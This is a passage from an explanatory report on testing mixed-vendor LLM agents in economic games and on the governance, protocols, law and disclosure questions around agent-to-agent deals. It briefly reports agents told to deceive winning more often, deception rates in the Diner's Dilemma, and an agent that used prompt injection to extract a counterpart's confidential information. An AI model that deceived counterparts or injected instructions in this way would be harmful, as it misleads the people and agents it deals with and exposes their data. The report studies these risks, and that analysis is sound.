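| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group total | 0.02 + 4 × 2.62 | 10.50 |
| Payoff gap | 0.02 − 2.62 | −2.60 |
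| Llama's change from its baseline | 0.02 − 2.99 | −2.97 |
| Each Claude agent's change from its baseline | 2.62 − 2.00 | +0.62 |
| Worst-off agent | Lowest of the five payoffs | 0.02 |

The group's mean payoff is 10.50 / 5 = 2.10. A group of five Claude agents averages 2.00, so replacing one of them with a Llama agent looks like a slight improvement if only the mean is considered. Shi and colleagues warn that aggregate measures can mask exploitation within a group, as the mean does here.

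The right comparison for the mixed group's total earnings is the sum of the five agents' own baselines, not the earnings of all-Claude groups. That sum is 2.99 + 4 × 2.00 = 10.99, which is 0.49 more than the five agents earned together. By that standard, mixing the models left the group slightly worse off overall. It also made the payoffs very unequal.

The group total also shows losses that the payoff gap does not. When a lone GPT agent announced first among Claude agents in Weakest Link, the gap was only −0.05, but the group total was 19.15, compared with 25.00 for five Claude agents.

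An owner choosing a model should also compare what different models earn in the same position in a group. Switching from Llama to GPT or Claude would recover 1.98 of the 2.97 lost here. The other 0.99 depended on the other agents being cooperative. The groups in the first two steps already provide these figures.

Testers should find the lowest payoff in each trial, then average those payoffs across trials. Suppose one diner earns −1.80 in every trial and the other four earn 3.20, but the loser sits in a different seat each time. Over many trials, every seat averages 2.20, which hides the loss. The average of the lowest payoffs is −1.80.

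### Which groups to test

If speaking order doesn't matter, the number of ways to fill n seats from k models is the binomial coefficient C(n + k − 1, n). For five seats, that is 21 combinations with three models and 252 with six. Shi and colleagues covered 15 of the 21. Counting each speaking order separately gives 3⁵ = 243 and 6⁵ = 7,776.

Shi and colleagues spent an average of about $13 on 20 trials of one group in one game, but the cost depends heavily on the models. By their prices and message lengths, an all-Llama group costs less than $1 and an all-Claude group about $27. At the average cost, testing all 21 combinations in one game would cost about $280, all 252 about $3,400, and all 7,776 orders roughly $104,000. They estimate that their whole experiment took 30 to 100 hours, with 10 to 20 trials running at a time.

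A real task could cost far more. In these games, each agent reads and writes about 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per round. An agent that reads contracts and searches a catalogue might process a hundred times as much, which would bring the cost of one group to about $1,300.

With six models, it makes sense to start with the six same-model groups and the 30 groups with a lone agent, at about $480 per game. The owner can then add the combinations it expects to see most often and a random sample of the rest. The random sample gives a fair estimate of the average result, but it can miss rare, serious losses. If 13 of the 252 combinations badly harm one of the agents, a random sample of 30 will miss all 13 about 18% of the time.

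It may therefore be better to run a few trials of many combinations, then more trials of those in which the worst-off agent did worst. The final estimate should use only the new trials. The lowest of many noisy results is usually low partly by chance, so including the first trials would exaggerate the loss.

### Counting trials instead of rounds

Agents carry their opinions of one another from round to round, so the ten rounds of one trial give less information than one round from each of ten trials. Since the agents in a trial also react to one another, Shi and colleagues' 1,000 decisions per combination are closer to 20 independent observations than to 1,000.

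When the lone Llama agent announced first in a group of Claude agents, it ordered cheap in 52% of its 200 rounds. If those rounds were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. At the other extreme, if the agent made the same choice in all ten rounds of each trial, there would be only 20 independent observations and the margin would be about 22 points. Each cheap order lowered the agent's payoff by 3.8, so the margin on its average payoff per round would be about 0.26 in the first case and 0.83 in the second.

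Llama's drop of 2.97 is far larger than either margin, but smaller differences are less certain. For example, a lone Llama agent among GPT agents earned 0.59 less when it announced last than when it announced first. That difference could be due to chance if the agent's choices varied little within a trial.

Shi and colleagues' published figures don't settle the matter. They say their standard deviations are across trials, but those for the payoffs of same-model groups appear to be across individual decisions. In the Diner's Dilemma, the all-Claude groups placed one cheap order out of 1,000. That gives a standard deviation of 0.14 across the 1,000 payoffs, which matches the published figure. The standard deviation across the 20 trial averages would be less than 0.01.

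For the same money, an owner could run 40 trials of five rounds instead of 20 trials of ten. This usually gives a more precise average but can't show what happens after round five. If the task varies, the owner should give every group the same cases, so that an easy contract doesn't make one model look better than another.

### When a model changes

Replacing a model voids the result for every group that included it. With three models and five seats, that is 15 of the 21 possible groups, and with six models, 126 of the 252. For a quick check, the owner can run only the new model's baseline and the lone-agent groups that contain the new model. With three models, this takes five groups and costs about $67 per game. With six models, it takes 11 groups.

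A new version needs testing with other models as well as against the baseline, because it could behave as before among its own copies but differently with others. Prompt changes need testing too. In Laustsen and colleagues' study of how models influence each other's opinions, removing a model's own earlier answer from its prompt could make another model far more influential.

An owner can schedule retests for its own updates, but another company may replace its agent's model without telling anyone. A test result for an open system therefore needs an expiry date, even if the owner changes nothing.

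### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Researchers were testing artificial agents with unfamiliar partners before LLM agents became common. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, consider a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The cars have to cope in either case, and the proportion might change from day to day.

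Melting Pot has over 80 test scenarios for agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). In most scenarios, the environment is familiar to the tested agents, but the "background" agents they play with are not. The tested agents are called residents when they outnumber the background agents and visitors when they are outnumbered. In a third mode, called universalization, every player is a copy of the same agent. In a test of vendors' models, these modes correspond to a model in the majority, a model in the minority, and a baseline in which all agents use the same model. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) also emphasizes unfamiliar partners, typically mixed with familiar ones.

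Melting Pot's main score is the average payoff of the tested agents, excluding the background agents. If Claude were the tested model in the Diner's Dilemma and a single Llama agent were the background, Claude would score an excellent 2.62 and Llama's 0.02 wouldn't count. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the background agents' payoffs, and how equal they are, as secondary scores. These matter as much as the main score to anyone responsible for the whole system.

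In Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues also found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward often did worse with unfamiliar agents than those trained to maximise their own. Llama's results in the Diner's Dilemma look similar, though there is no evidence of a shared cause. Melting Pot doesn't mix vendors, and its agents don't use language.

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, applied this approach to LLM agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its five text-based settings, which included haggling, collective action by workers and friends choosing a pub. Contestants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers tested them on new ones. Each agent's strategy was in the majority in some of these new scenarios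 and in the minority in others. The top five agents then played one another.

Some agents did moderately well at negotiating but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. The score is based on how much of the group cooperates, in scenarios designed so that an agent succeeds by finding gains for everyone. It gives little information about which agents lose when only some cooperate.

The contest didn't compare vendors. Contestants submitted only the scaffolding around the model, so that nobody could win by paying for a more powerful one. A test of vendors should keep the scaffolding the same and change the model. But the organisers' use of unseen scenarios is worth copying. A company that adjusts its agent's prompt while testing against GPT and Claude should keep a third vendor's model for the final test, or it may learn only that the prompt works against those two.

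*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mixes models from different vendors in a game that resembles the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two regions, and the first to achieve their goal wins. Players can negotiate in private, exchanging up to eight messages at a time, but nothing enforces their deals. The researchers randomly assigned seats to six models, a stronger and a weaker one from each of Google, OpenAI and xAI.

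The three stronger models performed about as well as the human players, while the weaker three did worse. Ability therefore seems to have mattered more than vendor in this game. But O'Neill and colleagues summarise each model's success as a single strength score, assuming that a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of all four players. Such a score can't show that a model does badly against one rival. In Mahmud and colleagues' tournaments, the models had no consistent order of strength, which suggests that such weaknesses can matter.

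In a game with exactly one winner, a tester also can't tell whether mixing models makes everyone worse off, because the group total is always one win. Every model has the same baseline, since when four copies of a model play each other, each copy wins 25% of the time on average.

O'Neill and colleagues also ran games in which they silenced one player while the other three kept talking. The silenced player won 12.3% of its games, compared with 22.2% for a player that could negotiate, which shows that being left out of the talks makes a player less likely to win. To learn how the talks affect the group, the researchers would have to silence all four players and use a measure other than wins.

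In their other experiments, adding a sentence to one player's prompt that told it to deceive others when necessary raised its win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. Telling it to push for more favourable deals raised the rate to 30.9%. Each result comes from 162 games, and neither would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the five changes the researchers tried, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. Still, an owner who tests against another vendor's model with only a neutral prompt may underestimate the risk. The test should include opponents told to bargain hard and to deceive.

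### Are small games too artificial?

Five diners choosing between two dishes arguably have little in common with agents that buy supplies or schedule deliveries. Deployed agents use tools, handle long documents and may have a person who can step in, and their payoffs are rarely known exactly. Shi and colleagues say their rates shouldn't be cited as estimates of deception in deployed systems outside the conditions they tested.

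The models may also recognise the games. The Diner's Dilemma is a textbook example, and the prompt for El Farol uses the bar's real name. A model that always orders the expensive dish might be repeating the textbook answer, and might behave differently in an unfamiliar situation with the same payoffs. A tester can check this by keeping the payoffs and changing the story, for example to departments sharing a software bill.

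Small games are useful mainly because they can isolate causes. In a real marketplace, agents on one vendor's model may earn less than others because their owners wrote worse prompts, set lower asking prices or traded in less profitable goods. Nobody can observe what the same agents would have earned with different partners. In a game, the tester can change one agent's model and leave everything else the same. Huang and colleagues similarly keep roles, prompts and objectives fixed while changing features such as who can talk to whom.

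The more realistic a test is, the harder it is to tell why a player lost. A player who loses in *Cooperate to Compete* may have believed a false promise, planned badly or had bad luck with the dice. In the simpler Diner's Dilemma, you can work out how often each side ordered the expensive dish from the payoffs alone.

Small games are therefore better for finding out whether and why a problem can occur than for predicting how large it will be in practice. A large gap in a game is a good reason to look for the same problem in the real task, but finding no gap is much weaker evidence that the real system is safe, because the game may leave out whatever would cause the harm.

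An owner can also use random assignment outside a game. In Project Deal, Anthropic randomly chose which people got the weaker Claude model in the mixed markets, so differences between the people were unlikely to explain the difference in prices. After tests in games and in a simulation of its own task, a company could run a similar trial with small purchase orders, assigning a model to each order at random and limiting each agent's spending.

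## Who sets the rules and who is responsible

A company may have nobody to blame even if its trial shows that its agent loses money to agents on another vendor's model. In Shi and colleagues' Diner's Dilemma, a lone Llama agent lost heavily among four Claude agents. The Claude agents mostly told the truth and followed their instructions to maximise their own payout, and nobody forced the Llama agent to order the cheap dish. Both developers could reasonably argue that their models had worked as intended.

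Reid and colleagues warn that some harms come from many individually reasonable actions, so the injured party has no single decisive contributor to hold responsible. Who can prevent such a harm depends mostly on who controls the system.

### Who can change the mix of models

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers, according to how much governance all the agents have in common.

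| | One owner | Shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A company's claims-processing agents | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace | A shopping agent on the public web |
| Who can find out which models take part | The owner | The participants, if their agreement requires disclosure | Nobody, reliably |
| Who can change the rules | The owner | The participants together, or the marketplace's operator | Nobody alone |

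The owner of a whole system can choose the models, test them together and replace any that do badly, so it makes sense to hold the owner responsible for the result. If a vendor runs an agent on the owner's behalf, Reid and colleagues treat the two companies as jointly deploying that agent.

A single owner also keeps whatever one of its agents takes from another, so a payoff gap between them hurts it only if the total falls. But the people the agents represent can still lose. In Project Deal, one company ran every agent on one vendor's models, and the employees with the weaker model still got worse prices.

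When several companies share a system, each governs its own agents under common rules. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow the same framework. Common rules matter most when restraint puts a company at a disadvantage. A company that tells its agents to limit their use of a shared resource will lose out to companies that don't, so Reid and colleagues want the shared framework to enforce the limit.

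In an open environment, nobody can impose such a limit. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unknown agent as untrustworthy and to restrict what their own agents can do. This protects each company that follows the advice but doesn't settle how the agents should treat one another. Ko and colleagues urge the field to pause large-scale deployment of systems that cross company boundaries until it has solved their main security problems. Such a pause would be hard to enforce because these systems often have no common authority.

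### What a message standard covers

Companies that want their agents to work together need at least a common message format. Google published one, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in April 2025. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the protocol's purpose as letting agents from different vendors cooperate without access to each other's internal state. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that more than 150 organisations support the protocol, which moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026.

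Suppose a buyer's agent has to buy 500 chairs. It first reads the Agent Card of the supplier's agent, a file with that agent's name, skills, address and login method. It then sends a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data. The supplier's agent can reply directly or open a task. The task moves through states such as "submitted", "working" and "input required", and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

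These states track the progress of the work but do not record what either side has promised. If the supplier's agent writes "we can deliver by Friday", the message is sent as ordinary text whether it is a forecast, an offer or a binding promise. Even "completed" means only that the supplier reports it has finished.

The protocol also doesn't reveal which model an agent runs on. Ghumare explains that A2A deliberately treats the other agent as opaque, so the buyer doesn't see its model, memory or plans. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists card fields for a provider and a version, but these describe the agent rather than its model, so a supplier could switch from GPT to Claude without changing either field.

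Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol supports signed cards, which let a reader check who issued a card and whether anyone has altered it. A signature doesn't show that the card describes the agent accurately. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (Lin, 2026) adds that a card doesn't determine what its holder is allowed to do, so operators still have to check credentials and decide which cards to trust.

A2A allows extensions, so a marketplace could add a field that marks a message as a binding promise. Its members would then have to agree on what makes a promise binding and how to tell whether an agent has kept it.

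### Private intentions or public commitments

Researchers argued about this long before LLM agents existed. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, defined messages by what the sender believes and intends. Under its definition, an agent may "inform" a reader of a claim only if the agent believes the claim and doesn't think the reader already has a view on whether it is true. The message is meant to make the reader believe the claim too. An agent that "agrees" to do something informs the reader that it intends to do it.

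Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages*, objected to defining messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions, because these are private and nobody else can check them. An agent built by another company may also have reasons to be insincere. He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A diner that says "I will order cheap" is then committed to the others to do so, whatever it privately intended.

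The two definitions give different verdicts on a diner that announces "cheap":

| Private intention | Order | By FIPA's definition | By Singh's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | Sincere | Commitment kept |
| Cheap | Expensive | Sincere, then changed its mind | Commitment broken |
| Expensive | Cheap | Insincere | Commitment kept |
| Expensive | Expensive | Insincere | Commitment broken |

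The other diners see only the announcement and the order, so they can't tell the second row from the fourth. This means they can't apply FIPA's test, but they can apply Singh's. Shi and colleagues could tell the rows apart only because they made each agent write down a private plan, which a competitor would have no reason to share.

Singh's approach still needs a record that both sides accept and an agreed description of what counts as keeping the commitment. It also needs a way to handle harmless breaches, such as the all-Llama groups' habit of announcing "expensive" and then ordering the cheap meal. Singh's work on commitments provides one, because whoever is owed a commitment can release the agent from it. The other diners would gladly do so here, since each cheap order lowers their share of the bill.

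### When two companies use a word differently

Agents can also disagree about what they have committed to. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence. Two companies' agents give the same word or data field different meanings, and each acts on its own reading, so neither notices the mismatch at first.

Reid and colleagues suggest that the companies define important terms such as "delivery" and "authorise payment" in their agreement, test their agents together, and settle in advance whose reading counts in a dispute. Before closing a deal, both agents could restate its terms in a standard form. A cooling-off period would then give people time to catch a mistake.

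They illustrate the need for such a period with an invented purchase of server hardware. The buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, agrees to a price above the new one. The agents understood each other, and the mistake was the buyer's alone. But the buyer can't cancel a deal with another company on its own, so it has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

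*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes three types of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Misunderstandings of this kind are miscoordination, in which agents with the same goals fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, such as price fixing. In one of the paper's examples of miscoordination, driving agents trained on different countries' rules for making way for an emergency vehicle can block the road even though each follows its own rule correctly.

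By these definitions, the losses in mixed Weakest Link groups come mostly from miscoordination, while those in the Diner's Dilemma come from conflict. Clearer language is more likely to help with miscoordination than with conflict. Hammond and colleagues also discuss "agentic inequality", in which some people benefit from having more capable agents than others, and warn that accountability becomes diffuse when many agents contribute to an outcome.

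After a loss, an investigator needs records from every company involved. Ko and colleagues note that each company keeps its own logs and that privacy rules can prevent it from sharing them in full. When a model processes text from another company, its output also has no label showing which input influenced it. Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the records of its own agents' actions and add them to a shared log. A signature doesn't prove that a record is true, but it stops the company from changing its account later. Such a log would show who announced and ordered what, which is enough for Singh's test, but it wouldn't show why an agent broke a commitment.

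These proposals rest on little evidence from mixed-vendor systems. Reid and colleagues offer their controls as options for each company to consider, and exclude law and policy recommendations from their scope.

### What existing law covers

Contract law already deals with software that makes agreements. In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Section 14 allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. A company whose agent accepts a poor price will therefore usually have to pay it.

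Courts can also hold a company responsible for what its software tells customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

In both situations, the company that deployed the software bears the loss first, whichever vendor supplied the model. It can recover money from the vendor only if their contract or some other rule allows it. It may also have a claim against the other side if its agent lied. But fraud generally requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or never meant to keep a promise, which raises the same difficulty as FIPA's definition. Hard but honest bargaining is normally legal, so the Llama agent's owner would have little basis for a claim against the owners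 of the truthful Claude agents.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires AI systems to disclose more to people than to other systems. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The article doesn't require the same notice to another company's agent, since it isn't a person, and nobody has to name the model. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on their models, but those companies' trading partners have no equivalent right.

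The Act places stricter duties on systems for listed high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Ordinary purchasing isn't on the list, so those duties wouldn't apply to a buyer's agent negotiating the price of chairs.

The EU guidance closest to this problem is the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025. For the most capable models, it lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider when they look for systemic risks. Systemic risks are very large in scale, so a developer could follow the code without ever measuring whether its model loses a single customer money in another party's system.

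Guidance written specifically for agents is mostly voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support work on security, identity and interoperability. Such standards could help agents identify and understand one another, but they don't address how agents should split any gains.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It asks organisations to limit what their agents can do and to keep people accountable for them. Reid and colleagues list it as guidance for single agents but also cite it for two measures that apply between companies: tracing where data came from and mapping which data crosses company boundaries.

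Consumer law is broader because it doesn't depend on the technology. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in the United States, and a 2005 EU directive bans practices that mislead consumers. The directive doesn't cover deals between two companies. Its test is usually how a practice would affect the average consumer, and it is unclear how a court would apply this if only the consumer's agent had read the seller's message. Reid and colleagues note that, more generally, many rules rest on broad principles that nobody has yet worked out for agents.

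None of these rules limits how much worse one vendor's model may do than another's. They would help most when an agent lied, exceeded its authority or hid from a person that it was an AI.

### How an agent should treat the other side

Until the law is clearer, developers have to make many of these decisions themselves. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, imagines an agent that haggles with a seller's agent over a used bike without consulting its user. How hard the agent bargains may depend partly on how its developer trained it.

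Anthropic is asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome, according to a Financial Times report cited in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*. It wants to develop "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. It is also considering how often an agent should consult its user, and how an agent can judge other agents' reliability without becoming ever more suspicious. The Financial Times report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper.

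An agent could carry a digitally signed document that confirms its user's instructions and goals and the rules it must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares this to a power of attorney. The other side could check that the agent has authority to make a deal, but it shouldn't see everything. A seller who learned that a buyer was willing to pay $60 would have no reason to accept $45. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent could avoid this problem by proving a specific claim, such as having enough money, without revealing its balance.

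Anthropic has tested how much worse agents do when they consider the other side. In September, 201 of its employees in six offices traded books through Claude agents. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half were also supposed to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Realtid reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to the stronger Opus improved its result by about 0.12, six times as much.

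The agents lost little by being considerate here, but they could lose much more in other settings. They all ran on models from the same vendor, and they were trading books. In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent that orders the cheap dish for the others' benefit gives up 3.8 each time. If Anthropic trained Claude to make such concessions and another vendor didn't do the same with its model, Claude's users would bear the loss.

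A vendor that supplies the agents on both sides has a different problem, because any norm it adopts would affect how they split the gains. A lawyer generally can't represent two opponents in the same negotiation, but two Claude agents may well negotiate with each other under a norm that Anthropic adopted and neither user chose. An industry standard would at least apply to all vendors, though buyers and sellers might still disagree about what is fair.

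Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and Realtid reports that warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. In one case, an agent tried to extract confidential information from its counterpart through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message so that the other model would follow them. A rule against this tactic would be easier to agree on than a rule about fair prices, because nobody would have to decide how to divide the gains.

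Anthropic's researchers also compare agents with human brokers. American stockbrokers must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price for their clients. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Because an agent's results depend on which models it interacts with, a certificate would be more useful if it listed the models the agent had been tested against.

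### Whether to disclose the model

Disclosure could mean telling the agent's client which model represents them, or telling the other side. The case for telling the client is stronger. In the book trades, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions, and people in Project Deal hardly noticed when they had the weaker model. A client who knows which model they have can ask for a better one or set a stricter price limit, and telling the client reveals nothing to the other side.

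The main argument for telling the other side which model an agent runs on is that test results are of little use to a company that doesn't know which models its agent will meet. A company whose Llama agent does badly among Claude agents could change the agent's instructions or use a different model before joining them. Disclosure would also show when supposedly independent agents all run on the same model and might make the same mistakes. If the other side also had to report model updates, a company would know when to repeat its tests.

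But the other side could use the same information against the company. A buyer who knew it faced a Qwen seller, which conceded most of the profit in Liang and Xu's bargaining game, could open with a much lower offer and wait. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may build a strategy around a flaw it finds in its counterpart, and that the more capable agent is better placed to do so. Full disclosure could therefore do the most damage to the agents that are already losing.

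Security is another common argument for secrecy, but hiding a model's name offers limited protection. An attacker who knows the model can tailor an attack to it, but Ko and colleagues cite research in which a single malicious string of text got past the safeguards of several companies' models. A regular trading partner may also be able to guess the model from how it writes or bargains.

A model's name can also mislead, because the same model may bargain differently under another prompt, and some agents switch between several models during one task. A rule requiring only the vendor's name would reveal even less, since the rate of misaligned emails in Li and colleagues' vending simulation varied much more between models than between vendors.

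Confidential disclosure to the operator is a reasonable compromise for a marketplace. Each company would report the exact model its agent uses and any changes to it, but its trading partners wouldn't see this. The operator could test the combinations of models that occur, watch for groups of agents that keep losing, and release the information if there is a dispute. It would also learn a lot about its members' weaknesses, so the agreement would have to prevent it from using that knowledge for its own agents.

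The open web has no operator to collect this information. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can require disclosure there and that agents can rarely verify what others disclose. An unknown agent can claim to run on Claude whether or not it does, so a careful owner would set the same spending limit in either case.
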